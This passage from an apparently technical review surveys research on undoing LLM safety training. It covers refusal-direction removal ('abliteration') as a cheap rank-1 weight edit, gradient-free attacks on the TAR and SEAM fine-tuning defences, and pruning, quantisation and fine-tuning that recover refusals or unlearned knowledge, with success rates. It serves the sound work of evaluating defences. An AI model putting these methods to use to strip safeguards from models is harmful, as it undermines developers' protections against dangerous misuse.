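The attacks raised both models' scores by nearly the same amount, and the model with latent training had the worse score to begin with. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also saw little overall difference when they added latent training to circuit breaking, though the combination resisted some prompt attacks better. Removing texts on dual-use biology from the data before any training did make the model resist fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 steps.

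In his 2025 talk, Casper similarly said that his own method, latent adversarial training, had improved the numbers but hadn't solved the problem as he had hoped. He set it aside for a while to work on evaluation.

Latent adversarial training remains a serious defence against jailbreaks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence, which adjusts activations as the model runs. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training reduced the model's usefulness noticeably more. Latent adversarial training also had about twice as much training data, and its balance between safety and usefulness is fixed once training ends, while an operator can adjust the other defence at any time.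 *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient form of latent adversarial training, so far tested only on models that classify text.

### Removing a refusal direction

An attacker can also change activations without optimising anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones. The result is a vector pointing in a direction along which the model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

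In each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one such direction that controlled refusal. When they removed the part of the activations lying along it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added this direction to the activations during harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

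An attacker fits an optimised perturbation to a target response and can use any direction to do so. Unless the tester takes precautions, the perturbation might encode the answer, as Chen and colleagues showed with soft prompts. Removing a direction requires no target response or gradients. It takes away one dimension out of several thousand and adds nothing, so any harmful content in the reply must come from the model. This makes removal a cleaner test of whether refusal masks a capability, but also a narrower one, because it reveals only what that direction suppressed and can't restore knowledge that unlearning has removed.

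Refusal-direction removal, which is not one of the ten methods, belongs to both kinds of model manipulation. It is a latent-space attack when applied while the model runs, but the attacker can instead edit the weights so that no layer adds anything along the direction. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, and the edited model can be saved and shared like any other. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing the direction cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

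The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

As a jailbreak, it worked on 79.2% of HarmBench requests to Qwen-7B, about the same as GCG with a separate suffix for each request. On Llama-2-7B, it worked on 79.9% of requests without the developer's standing safety instructions, but on only 22.6% with them. Someone running a downloaded model can leave those instructions out.

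Arditi and colleagues also found a link to attacks on the prompt. They took a suffix that defeated refusal in Qwen-1.8B and measured how strongly the refusal direction appeared in the activations. With the suffix, harmful requests scored about the same as harmless ones, whereas random suffixes of the same length had little effect. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This supports Casper's suggestion that prompts and manipulations can work through the same circuitry, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

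Later studies have found that refusal is more complex than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on a lack of ability, and found distinct directions for them. Removing a direction left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbroken model may still internally classify a request as harmful. These studies don't overturn the original finding that removing one direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction means.

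Latent adversarial training showed no benefit against this attack in one test, even though it trains a model under disturbances to the same activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) took three versions of Llama-2-7B and removed each version's own refusal direction. The ordinary chat model still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the version with latent training 16.9% and the version with embedding training 38.1%. The gap between the first two figures is small enough to be chance, but latent training clearly did worse than embedding training.

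Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the latent-trained model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model. A more concentrated representation is easier to remove. Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to spread refusal over many directions. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective against the other two versions.

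### Defeating fine-tuning defences without fine-tuning

Some developers of open-weight models try to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether an attacker facing such a defence needs to fine-tune at all. They tested TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, and SEAM, which causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model's general abilities. They used two attacks that don't require gradients: removing the refusal direction, widely known as abliteration, and prefilling the response with a fixed opening.

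On the defended models, the attack success rate rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defence and benchmark. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Benchmark | Defence | No attack (%) | Prefilling (%) | Direction removed (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
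| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against direction removal. This makes sense, because both defences are meant to stop an attacker from training harmful behaviour into the model, whereas the model already had the harmful knowledge and only refusal prevented it from sharing that knowledge.

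The figures for direction removal overstate what a single edited model can do, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the attack on this model, with different layers and strengths, and counted a request as broken if any variant worked. A single variant chosen at random succeeded on only 4% to 5% of requests to the SEAM model. But an attacker can test variants on a few requests first. The best one found that way succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, though only 8% on HarmBench. With the ten best variants, success was 70% or higher on all three benchmarks, so an attacker needs only a handful of edited models.

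TAR resisted much better in the main comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The main comparison gives a HarmBench success rate of 33%, but the paper also reports 77% under what it describes as the same full search. In a separate comparison with a different judge, direction removal succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests to a TAR model, compared with 26% in the main comparison. Protection also varied between model families. Among the smallest models with TAR, the attack succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma.

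TAR also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.0% without an added defence to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. As in the unlearning experiments, some of TAR's resistance may come from general damage to the model.

Kuo and colleagues propose a countermeasure, abliteration-resistant tuning. During training, the software removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, measures how readily the altered copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original's weights to make those answers less likely. They report that this typically lowers the success rate of direction removal by 10 to 20 percentage points. On Gemma-3-1B, the rate fell from 80% to 64% when the tuning was added to SEAM and from 76% to 55% when it was added to TAR. Used alone, the tuning lowered the rate from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

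On its own, the tuning did not protect Llama-3.1-8B against fine-tuning attacks, which succeeded on about 77% of requests with or without it. Combining the tuning with TAR gave the best protection against fine-tuning and nearly the best against direction removal, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and direction removal on 67%.

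## Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text

Unlike removing a refusal direction, which is a deliberate attack, pruning a model or fine-tuning it on harmless text can weaken its safety training by accident, because neither requires harmful examples, a target response or knowledge of how the model refuses.

### How Wanda chooses which weights to delete

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is computing weighted sums of its inputs, *y*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *W*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>. Pruning sets some of the weights *W*<sub>ij</sub> to zero, and the standard rule is to remove the smallest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* why this rule works badly on large language models. A few inputs are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a tiny weight on one of them can affect the output more than a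 large weight on a typical input.

Their method, Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), gives each weight the score

*S*<sub>ij</sub> = |*W*<sub>ij</sub>| · ‖*X*<sub>j</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>,

where ‖*X*<sub>j</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> is the norm of input *j* over all the tokens in a sample of ordinary text. If an input has the values 3 and −4 on two tokens, its norm is 5. Deleting a weight changes the output on each token by the weight times the input, and the norm of those changes is exactly *S*<sub>ij</sub>. The score therefore measures how much the output would change if that weight alone disappeared. It ignores interactions, such as two weights whose effects cancel out.

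Suppose an output has the four weights below and the software has to delete one.

| Weight | Size | Norm of its input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |

Pruning by size would delete A, which contributes the most to the output. Wanda keeps A and deletes B, although B is 15 times larger.

Wanda compares weights separately for each output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. It works through the layers in order and recomputes the inputs as it goes, because a pruned layer passes on slightly different activations. Sun and colleagues used a sample of 128 passages of web text and did not retrain the model afterwards. When they used Wanda to delete half the weights in Llama-2-7B's layers, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2%. Deleting the smallest half of the weights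 instead lowered it to 51.1%. With Wanda, Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 67.0%.

Che and colleagues deleted only the lowest-scoring 15% of weights, about a billion in a model the size of Llama-3-8B. They count 224 forward passes for the attack, which is also the number of weight matrices in the model's 32 layers. Pruning this light probably leaves general ability almost intact, so if it increases the amount of dangerous biology the model reveals, the suppression was more fragile than the model's other abilities.

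### Pruning can also strengthen refusal

Wanda could in principle be especially damaging to safety training because its scores depend on the sample text. An input that is large only when the model reads a harmful request would be close to zero on ordinary web text, so the weights attached to it would score low. If refusal depended on such weights, Wanda would delete them early and leave everyday abilities intact.

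By contrast, *Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that pruning safety-trained models with Wanda, without any fine-tuning, made them more resistant to jailbreaks. The paper also cites a review in which experiments on compression and robustness gave conflicting results, apparently because the methods and their implementation differed. Pruning may have increased resistance to jailbreaks because a jailbreak only works if the model can follow it, and slight damage may impair the model's ability to follow an elaborate prompt before it impairs refusal. That would not help an unlearned model, because answering a multiple-choice question doesn't require following a complicated prompt.

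Since the effect can go in either direction, a developer can't assume that safety test results for the full model also hold for a compressed one.

### Quantisation and unlearned knowledge

Quantisation, which is not one of the ten methods, compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. People often use it to run open-weight models on modest hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can undo unlearning. When the unlearning method also protected general ability, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantisation and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

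One of their tests used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and fan-written reference pages about the series as the retain set. They gave each model the start of a passage from the novels and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, with 100 for a perfect match. Two of the unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, and two use negative preference optimisation, which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. To limit the damage, each method also either trains on the retain set or keeps the model's probabilities on it close to the original model's.

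| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels, no unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels' forget set | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, trained on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, probabilities kept close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference method, trained on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Preference method, probabilities kept close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

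The comparison model in the second row scored no higher after quantisation, so rounding the weights doesn't create knowledge of the novels. The knowledge must have been in the unlearned models all along. The first gradient-ascent model's score here stayed fairly low, but its score on questions about the books rose from 2.9 to 33.7 after quantisation, close to the quantised original's 36.8.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by rounding. With *N* bits, quantisation replaces a weight *w* with

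*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

In the paper's example, the largest weight in a group is 200, which makes the step Δ equal to 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 40 to 44. At 4 bits, both values round to 50, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 40.6 and 43.8, so most of the change remains. This matches the table, where 8-bit quantisation made little difference.

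Unlearning changes weights only slightly, to preserve the model's other abilities. The three unlearning benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used learning rates of at most 10<sup>−5</sup>, while Meta's peak rate in training Llama-3-8B was 30 times that. Quantisation also restored harmless knowledge that unlearning had damaged. It raised the score on questions about the retain set from 33.7 to 51.3 for the gradient-ascent model whose probabilities stayed close to the original's, and the quantised original scored 50.5. So rounding seems to have cancelled the whole unlearning update, including its side effects.

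The explanation is only approximate, because rounding doesn't erase every small change. A weight near the boundary between two steps can cross it after a small change. In the example, a weight that moves by 4 has about a 16% chance of crossing, in which case its rounded value changes by 25. Rounding therefore cancels most small changes and exaggerates a few. Judging by the results, the exaggerated changes are not enough to keep the knowledge suppressed.

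More sophisticated quantisation methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results on a second forget set, which consisted of BBC news articles. Gradient ascent with no protection for other abilities withstood quantisation completely, but only because the model scored zero on everything, including the material it was meant to retain.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive quantisation by using a higher learning rate but changing only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. For the preference method with retain-set training, this cut the 4-bit model's match with the novels from 66.0 to 0.0. For gradient ascent with retain-set training, it lowered the model's scores before quantisation from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and from 6.7 to zero on a test of factual knowledge. The results depended strongly on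 the settings. A developer using this approach would have to choose between damaging the model with large changes and making changes so small that rounding erases them.

These experiments concern novels and news, not dangerous biology. Quantisation also has no obvious way to restore knowledge that a model never learned or that training has thoroughly removed. But the experiments show that someone could accidentally recover suppressed knowledge just by making a model small enough to run on a laptop.

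### Early experiments with harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots on ordinary data to see whether they would still refuse harmful requests. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. After a single pass through the data, each model received 330 harmful requests based on activities that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

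| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

For Llama-2, Qi and colleagues had followed Meta's recommended settings. Less cautious settings, with larger or noisier training steps, generally harmed safety more, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues suspected that overfitting eventually made the model worse at answering harmful requests too.

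The kind of harmless data matters a great deal. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples in Alpaca that do the most damage. One of their methods chose examples whose activations resembled those of harmful answers. The other used gradients. If **g**(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, one small training step on *z* lowers the loss on another example *z*′ by about

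η **g**(*z*) · **g**(*z*′),

where η is the learning rate. They averaged the gradients for ten harmful answers and, separately, for refusals of the same ten requests. They then favoured harmless examples that would make the harmful answers more likely and the refusals less likely.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned separately on several datasets and tested with the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. GPT-3.5 judged the replies. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was zero.

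| Data used for fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0 |
| 100 selected by activations | 71.0 |
| 100 selected by gradients | 66.5 |
| 100 ranked lowest by gradients | 3.8 |
| 100 examples that ask for lists | 39.4 |
| 100 examples about mathematics | 56.3 |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8 |
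| All of Alpaca | 34.6 |

The selected examples were harmless to read, but they damaged refusal as much as openly harmful ones. Many were lists or sums. Because the search by He and colleagues was for the worst data, the 71% doesn't represent a typical accident. The 13% for random examples is closer, though it varied widely between runs. Still, a company could easily have a dataset of mostly lists or mathematics. After training on 100 random school mathematics problems from a standard dataset, Llama-2 answered 41.0% of the harmful requests.

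Their mathematics experiment also suggests that safer data can be nearly as useful. Training on the 100 problems with the lowest gradient ranking led to harmful answers on 19.4% of requests, compared with 53.4% for the highest-ranked 100. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 18.4% before training to 19.2% with the lowest-ranked set and 21.0% with the highest-ranked set. These gains are small, however, so neither set taught the model much mathematics.

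The damaging examples also weakened the safety of models other than the one used to find them. Llama-3-8B answered 57.0% of harmful requests after training on the examples selected by activations, and 25.9% after training on random ones. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Che and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models with LoRA on Wikipedia text, which is further from the models' safety training than Alpaca is. Their retain set also came from Wikipedia, so the attack resembled the retain half of unlearning without the forget half. The text taught the models no dangerous biology, and any they recovered had to come from their own weights. Related biology papers are also harmless, but training on them can restore more of the removed knowledge.

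For models with refusal training, the main description of the study also names Wikipedia as the harmless text, but the list of settings names UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The difference matters because conversations, unlike encyclopedia articles, teach a model to answer requests. In the unlearning experiments, harmless fine-tuning and pruning tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

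In TamperBench (2026), Hossain and colleagues trained models on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, once with LoRA and once with full-parameter fine-tuning. They scored the models' replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 across the two attacks using harmless text, compared with 0.85 across the malicious attacks. They report that fine-tuning on harmless text made models more harmful with little loss of ability.

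The score of 0.35 is close to a worst case for harmless data. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the one that gave the most harmful replies without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. A developer fine-tuning for ordinary business would choose settings for other reasons and might do less damage. The search also varied how the software marks the user's and the model's turns, so training on the books may not account for the whole effect.

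Contrastive representation learning is a defence that trains a model to group its internal representations of harmful prompts together, so that it can't give detailed answers to them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious fine-tuning stayed at 0.85. A defence that reduces accidental damage from fine-tuning may therefore offer no protection against someone who is trying to break it.

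*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, also found that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can compromise models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Across the attacks it tested, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The percentages for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are therefore poor predictors of the results for a current model.

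### Why unrelated training weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. Further training may overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training a model to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. The second cause could explain the damage from Alpaca and Dolly, where the answers always follow the instructions. It seems less able to explain the damage from passages of books, which contain no instructions.

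Overwriting fits more of the results. Larger training steps did more damage, as one would expect if they moved the weights further from where safety training had left them. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data also helped. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. But with 1,000 refusals it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. The damage was also uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weakest areas. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less well, though they also consider bias in the models' earlier training data as a possible cause.

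However, the amount of training can't be the only factor. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 selected examples did twice as much damage as training on all of Alpaca, while training on 100 others did hardly any. This suggests that the direction in which training moves the weights matters as well as the distance. On average, the gradients for lists and mathematics pointed very slightly in the same direction as those for harmful answers. Their cosine similarities were 0.05 and 0.01, compared with −0.04 for random examples, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

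These similarities are tiny, and similarity to harmful answers did not reliably predict which examples would weaken safety most. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by that measure alone, fine-tuning on the top 100 examples led to harmful answers on 46.6% of requests, compared with 53.1% for the bottom 100. The ranking worked only after they also used the gradients for refusals. Harmless data may weaken safety mainly by making refusals less likely, without making the model more inclined to give harmful answers.

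That would fit another explanation, that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with an apology will probably refuse, while one that begins with "1." will probably write a list. He and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but two of their results support it. Gradients were more informative when they used only the first ten tokens of each answer. Rewriting random answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, also raised the rate of harmful answers from 13.0% to 55.5% without changing the questions. But the rewriting could change the format of the whole answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the opening.

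Prefilling tests the idea more directly, but the results are mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it made Llama-3-8B far more compliant, while Kuo and colleagues found that it had only a small effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Evidently, either refusal in the newer model involves more than the opening words, or Kuo and colleagues chose a weak opening.

Another possibility is that refusal depends on a small number of weights, which unrelated training could easily disturb. A defence called RSN-Tune relies on this idea. It looks for "safety neurons", units in the network that are consistently active on harmful requests, leaves out any that general tasks also need, and trains the rest so that the model refuses such requests. If those neurons controlled refusal, strengthening them should keep harmless fine-tuning from weakening it. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence of this protection with either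 their own version or the inventors' code. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the method may have picked the wrong neurons or trained them badly.

A single direction in the activations can depend on weights spread across every layer, so the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is not evidence that refusal depends on a small set of weights. The pruning results don't settle the question either, because Wanda might delete the crucial weights in one model and keep them in another.

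For unlearned models, the best-supported explanation is the one Zhang and colleagues give for quantisation, which is that unlearning suppresses knowledge through small weight changes without removing it. Further training could cancel those changes, even on text unrelated to the forgotten subject. But fine-tuning adjusts weights using gradients, while quantisation rounds them, so an unlearned model that withstands one could still fail against the other.

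## Fine-tuning that brings suppressed behaviour back

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken safety training by accident, but an attacker who wants to remove that training will choose text for that purpose. The attacker needs no special algorithm, since businesses use the same procedure and software to adapt models to their own work. Hossain and colleagues count dozens of defences proposed in the past several years, but few of those tested by outsiders have held up.

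### Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA

Full-parameter fine-tuning gives the attacker the most freedom but takes several times as much memory as running the model, because Adam, the most common training algorithm, stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains far fewer numbers. Its correction to a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

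*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in *W*.

The correction *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but its rank limits the forms it can take. With rank 1, for example, *B* could be the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* the row (0.1, 0, −0.2). The rows of *BA* are then (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0.2, 0, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0), all multiples of *A*. A correction of rank 16 can depend on only 16 independent directions in a layer's input and change the output along only 16.

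That should be plenty for removing refusal. When Kuo and colleagues edited a refusal direction out of a model's weights, they replaced *W* with

*W*(*I* − α**rr**<sup>T</sup>) = *W* − α(*W***r**)**r**<sup>T</sup>,

where **r** is the direction, α is the strength of the edit and *I* is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The correction is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank 1. LoRA has to find a useful correction by gradient descent and may settle on a different one, but at rank 16 it has ample room for an edit like this.

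After training, the attacker can add *BA* to *W* to get an ordinary model, or share the two thin matrices as a small file called an adapter. Li, Liu and colleagues say people commonly share adapters openly. One person can therefore do the training, and others only have to download the result.

### The text the attacker trains on

To undo refusal training, an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Kuo and colleagues note that this often removes only the refusal, because the model already has the harmful knowledge.

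An attacker who wants to undo unlearning can train on the forget set or the retain set. The forget set covers the subject of the test, so a higher score after training on it might partly reflect fresh learning. The retain set covers harmless related material, such as general biology. It is also easier to find a substitute for, because anyone can collect ordinary biology articles, while researchers have to apply for access to the WMDP forget set on biology.

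Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, base a test for unlearning on this difference. In their view, unlearning has failed if someone can recover much of the knowledge without changing the weights, or by training the model on text largely unrelated to that knowledge.

### Early attacks on refusal and unlearning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who measured the accidental damage from Alpaca and Dolly in 2023, also fine-tuned on openly harmful examples, and ten were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo give harmful answers. In the same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that LoRA efficiently undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat. Size has not protected newer models either. Hossain and colleagues used only 64 harmful examples to make Llama-3-70B at least as harmful as its smaller relative.

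Łucki and colleagues used the same kind of attack on unlearning. They fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before any protection. One version had undergone unlearning by RMU and another by negative preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained the third to refuse questions on the same subjects. They scored each model by the answer letter it gave the highest probability, so a refusal in words didn't count as ignorance.

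| WMDP-Bio score (%) | RMU | Negative preference optimisation | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After ten retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered completely. The ten-sample attack lowered general knowledge by less than two percentage points.

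RMU recovered fastest, although it had withstood all of Jang and colleagues' rewordings and probes. Łucki and colleagues also brought its score back up to 64.7% without training, by removing the direction in which its activations differed from the original model's at each layer. Resistance to prompts and probes is therefore poor evidence that unlearning will survive an attacker who has the weights.

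Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on related text can bring back an unlearned fact that the text doesn't contain. Earlier researchers had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions. To avoid this problem, Hu and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark, which has questions and answers about invented authors. They made a small model unlearn ten of these authors, then retrained it on questions and answers that never mentioned one chosen book by each. When the unlearning had been light, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. It could hardly have guessed the titles of invented books, so they must have survived in its weights.

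Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover. Longer retraining didn't always help, since the success rate fell after about 40 steps. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the name "Hermione Granger", which a model recovered after retraining on Harry Potter passages about other characters.

Hu and colleagues also retrained models on general background from public medical articles, after checking that the text answered none of the test questions. On one question about influenza, GPT-4 scored the original model's reply 8 for relevance, the unlearned model's 1 and the retrained model's 8. A relevant reply may still be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the recovered titles. They explain the results by saying that facts that often occur together in training become linked in the model, so strengthening one also strengthens the other.

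### Building resistance into the weights

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect customers' training data, intervene during training or repair the model afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, so any protection must already be in the weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such defences into two strategies, anchoring and self-destruction. Anchoring tries to stop harmful training from working, while self-destruction lets the training work but tries to make it ruin the model's other abilities.

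TAR is an anchoring defence. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning or refusal training, then repeat four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
2. Measure how far the copy has recovered the forbidden behaviour, and compute the gradient of that measure.
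3. Compute a second gradient that keeps the original model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.
4. Change the original model's weights using both gradients.

If θ stands for the weights, the software is minimising

λ<sub>1</sub> · *L*<sub>resist</sub>(attack(θ)) + λ<sub>2</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ),

with the first term averaged over several kinds of attack. Computing its exact gradient would mean differentiating through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed displacement **d**, so that attack(θ) = θ + **d**, and use the gradient at the displaced weights.

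When *L*<sub>resist</sub> rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore maximised the entropy of the copy's predictions, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is highest when every token is equally likely. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout its 64 steps.

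They then attacked the finished models with up to 26 different attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. The table gives the average scores on WMDP for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Subject | Original model (%) | RMU, before attack (%) | RMU, after attacks (%) | TAR, before attack (%) | TAR, after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
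| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR worked much better than any earlier defence tested, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It helped much less with refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

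Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that they had not trained the model to resist prompts, that they had excluded attackers who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost, and that some LoRA attacks had succeeded. They described their result as evidence that progress was possible.

SEAM is a self-destruction defence that doesn't simulate an attack during training. It trains the model to minimise the cosine of the angle between **g**<sub>h</sub>, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and **g**<sub>b</sub>, the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. With the gradients opposed, a small harmful training step with learning rate η changes the loss on harmless text by about −η **g**<sub>h</sub> · **g**<sub>b</sub>, which is positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful. This is a first-order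 estimate, however, and nothing keeps the gradients opposed once training has moved the weights far from where they started.

### Repeating the attacks on TAR

TAR's average of 35.2% for biology could come from 26 attacks that each raised the score slightly above chance, or from 20 attacks that left it at 26% and six that raised it to 66%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the average is a poor measure of security.

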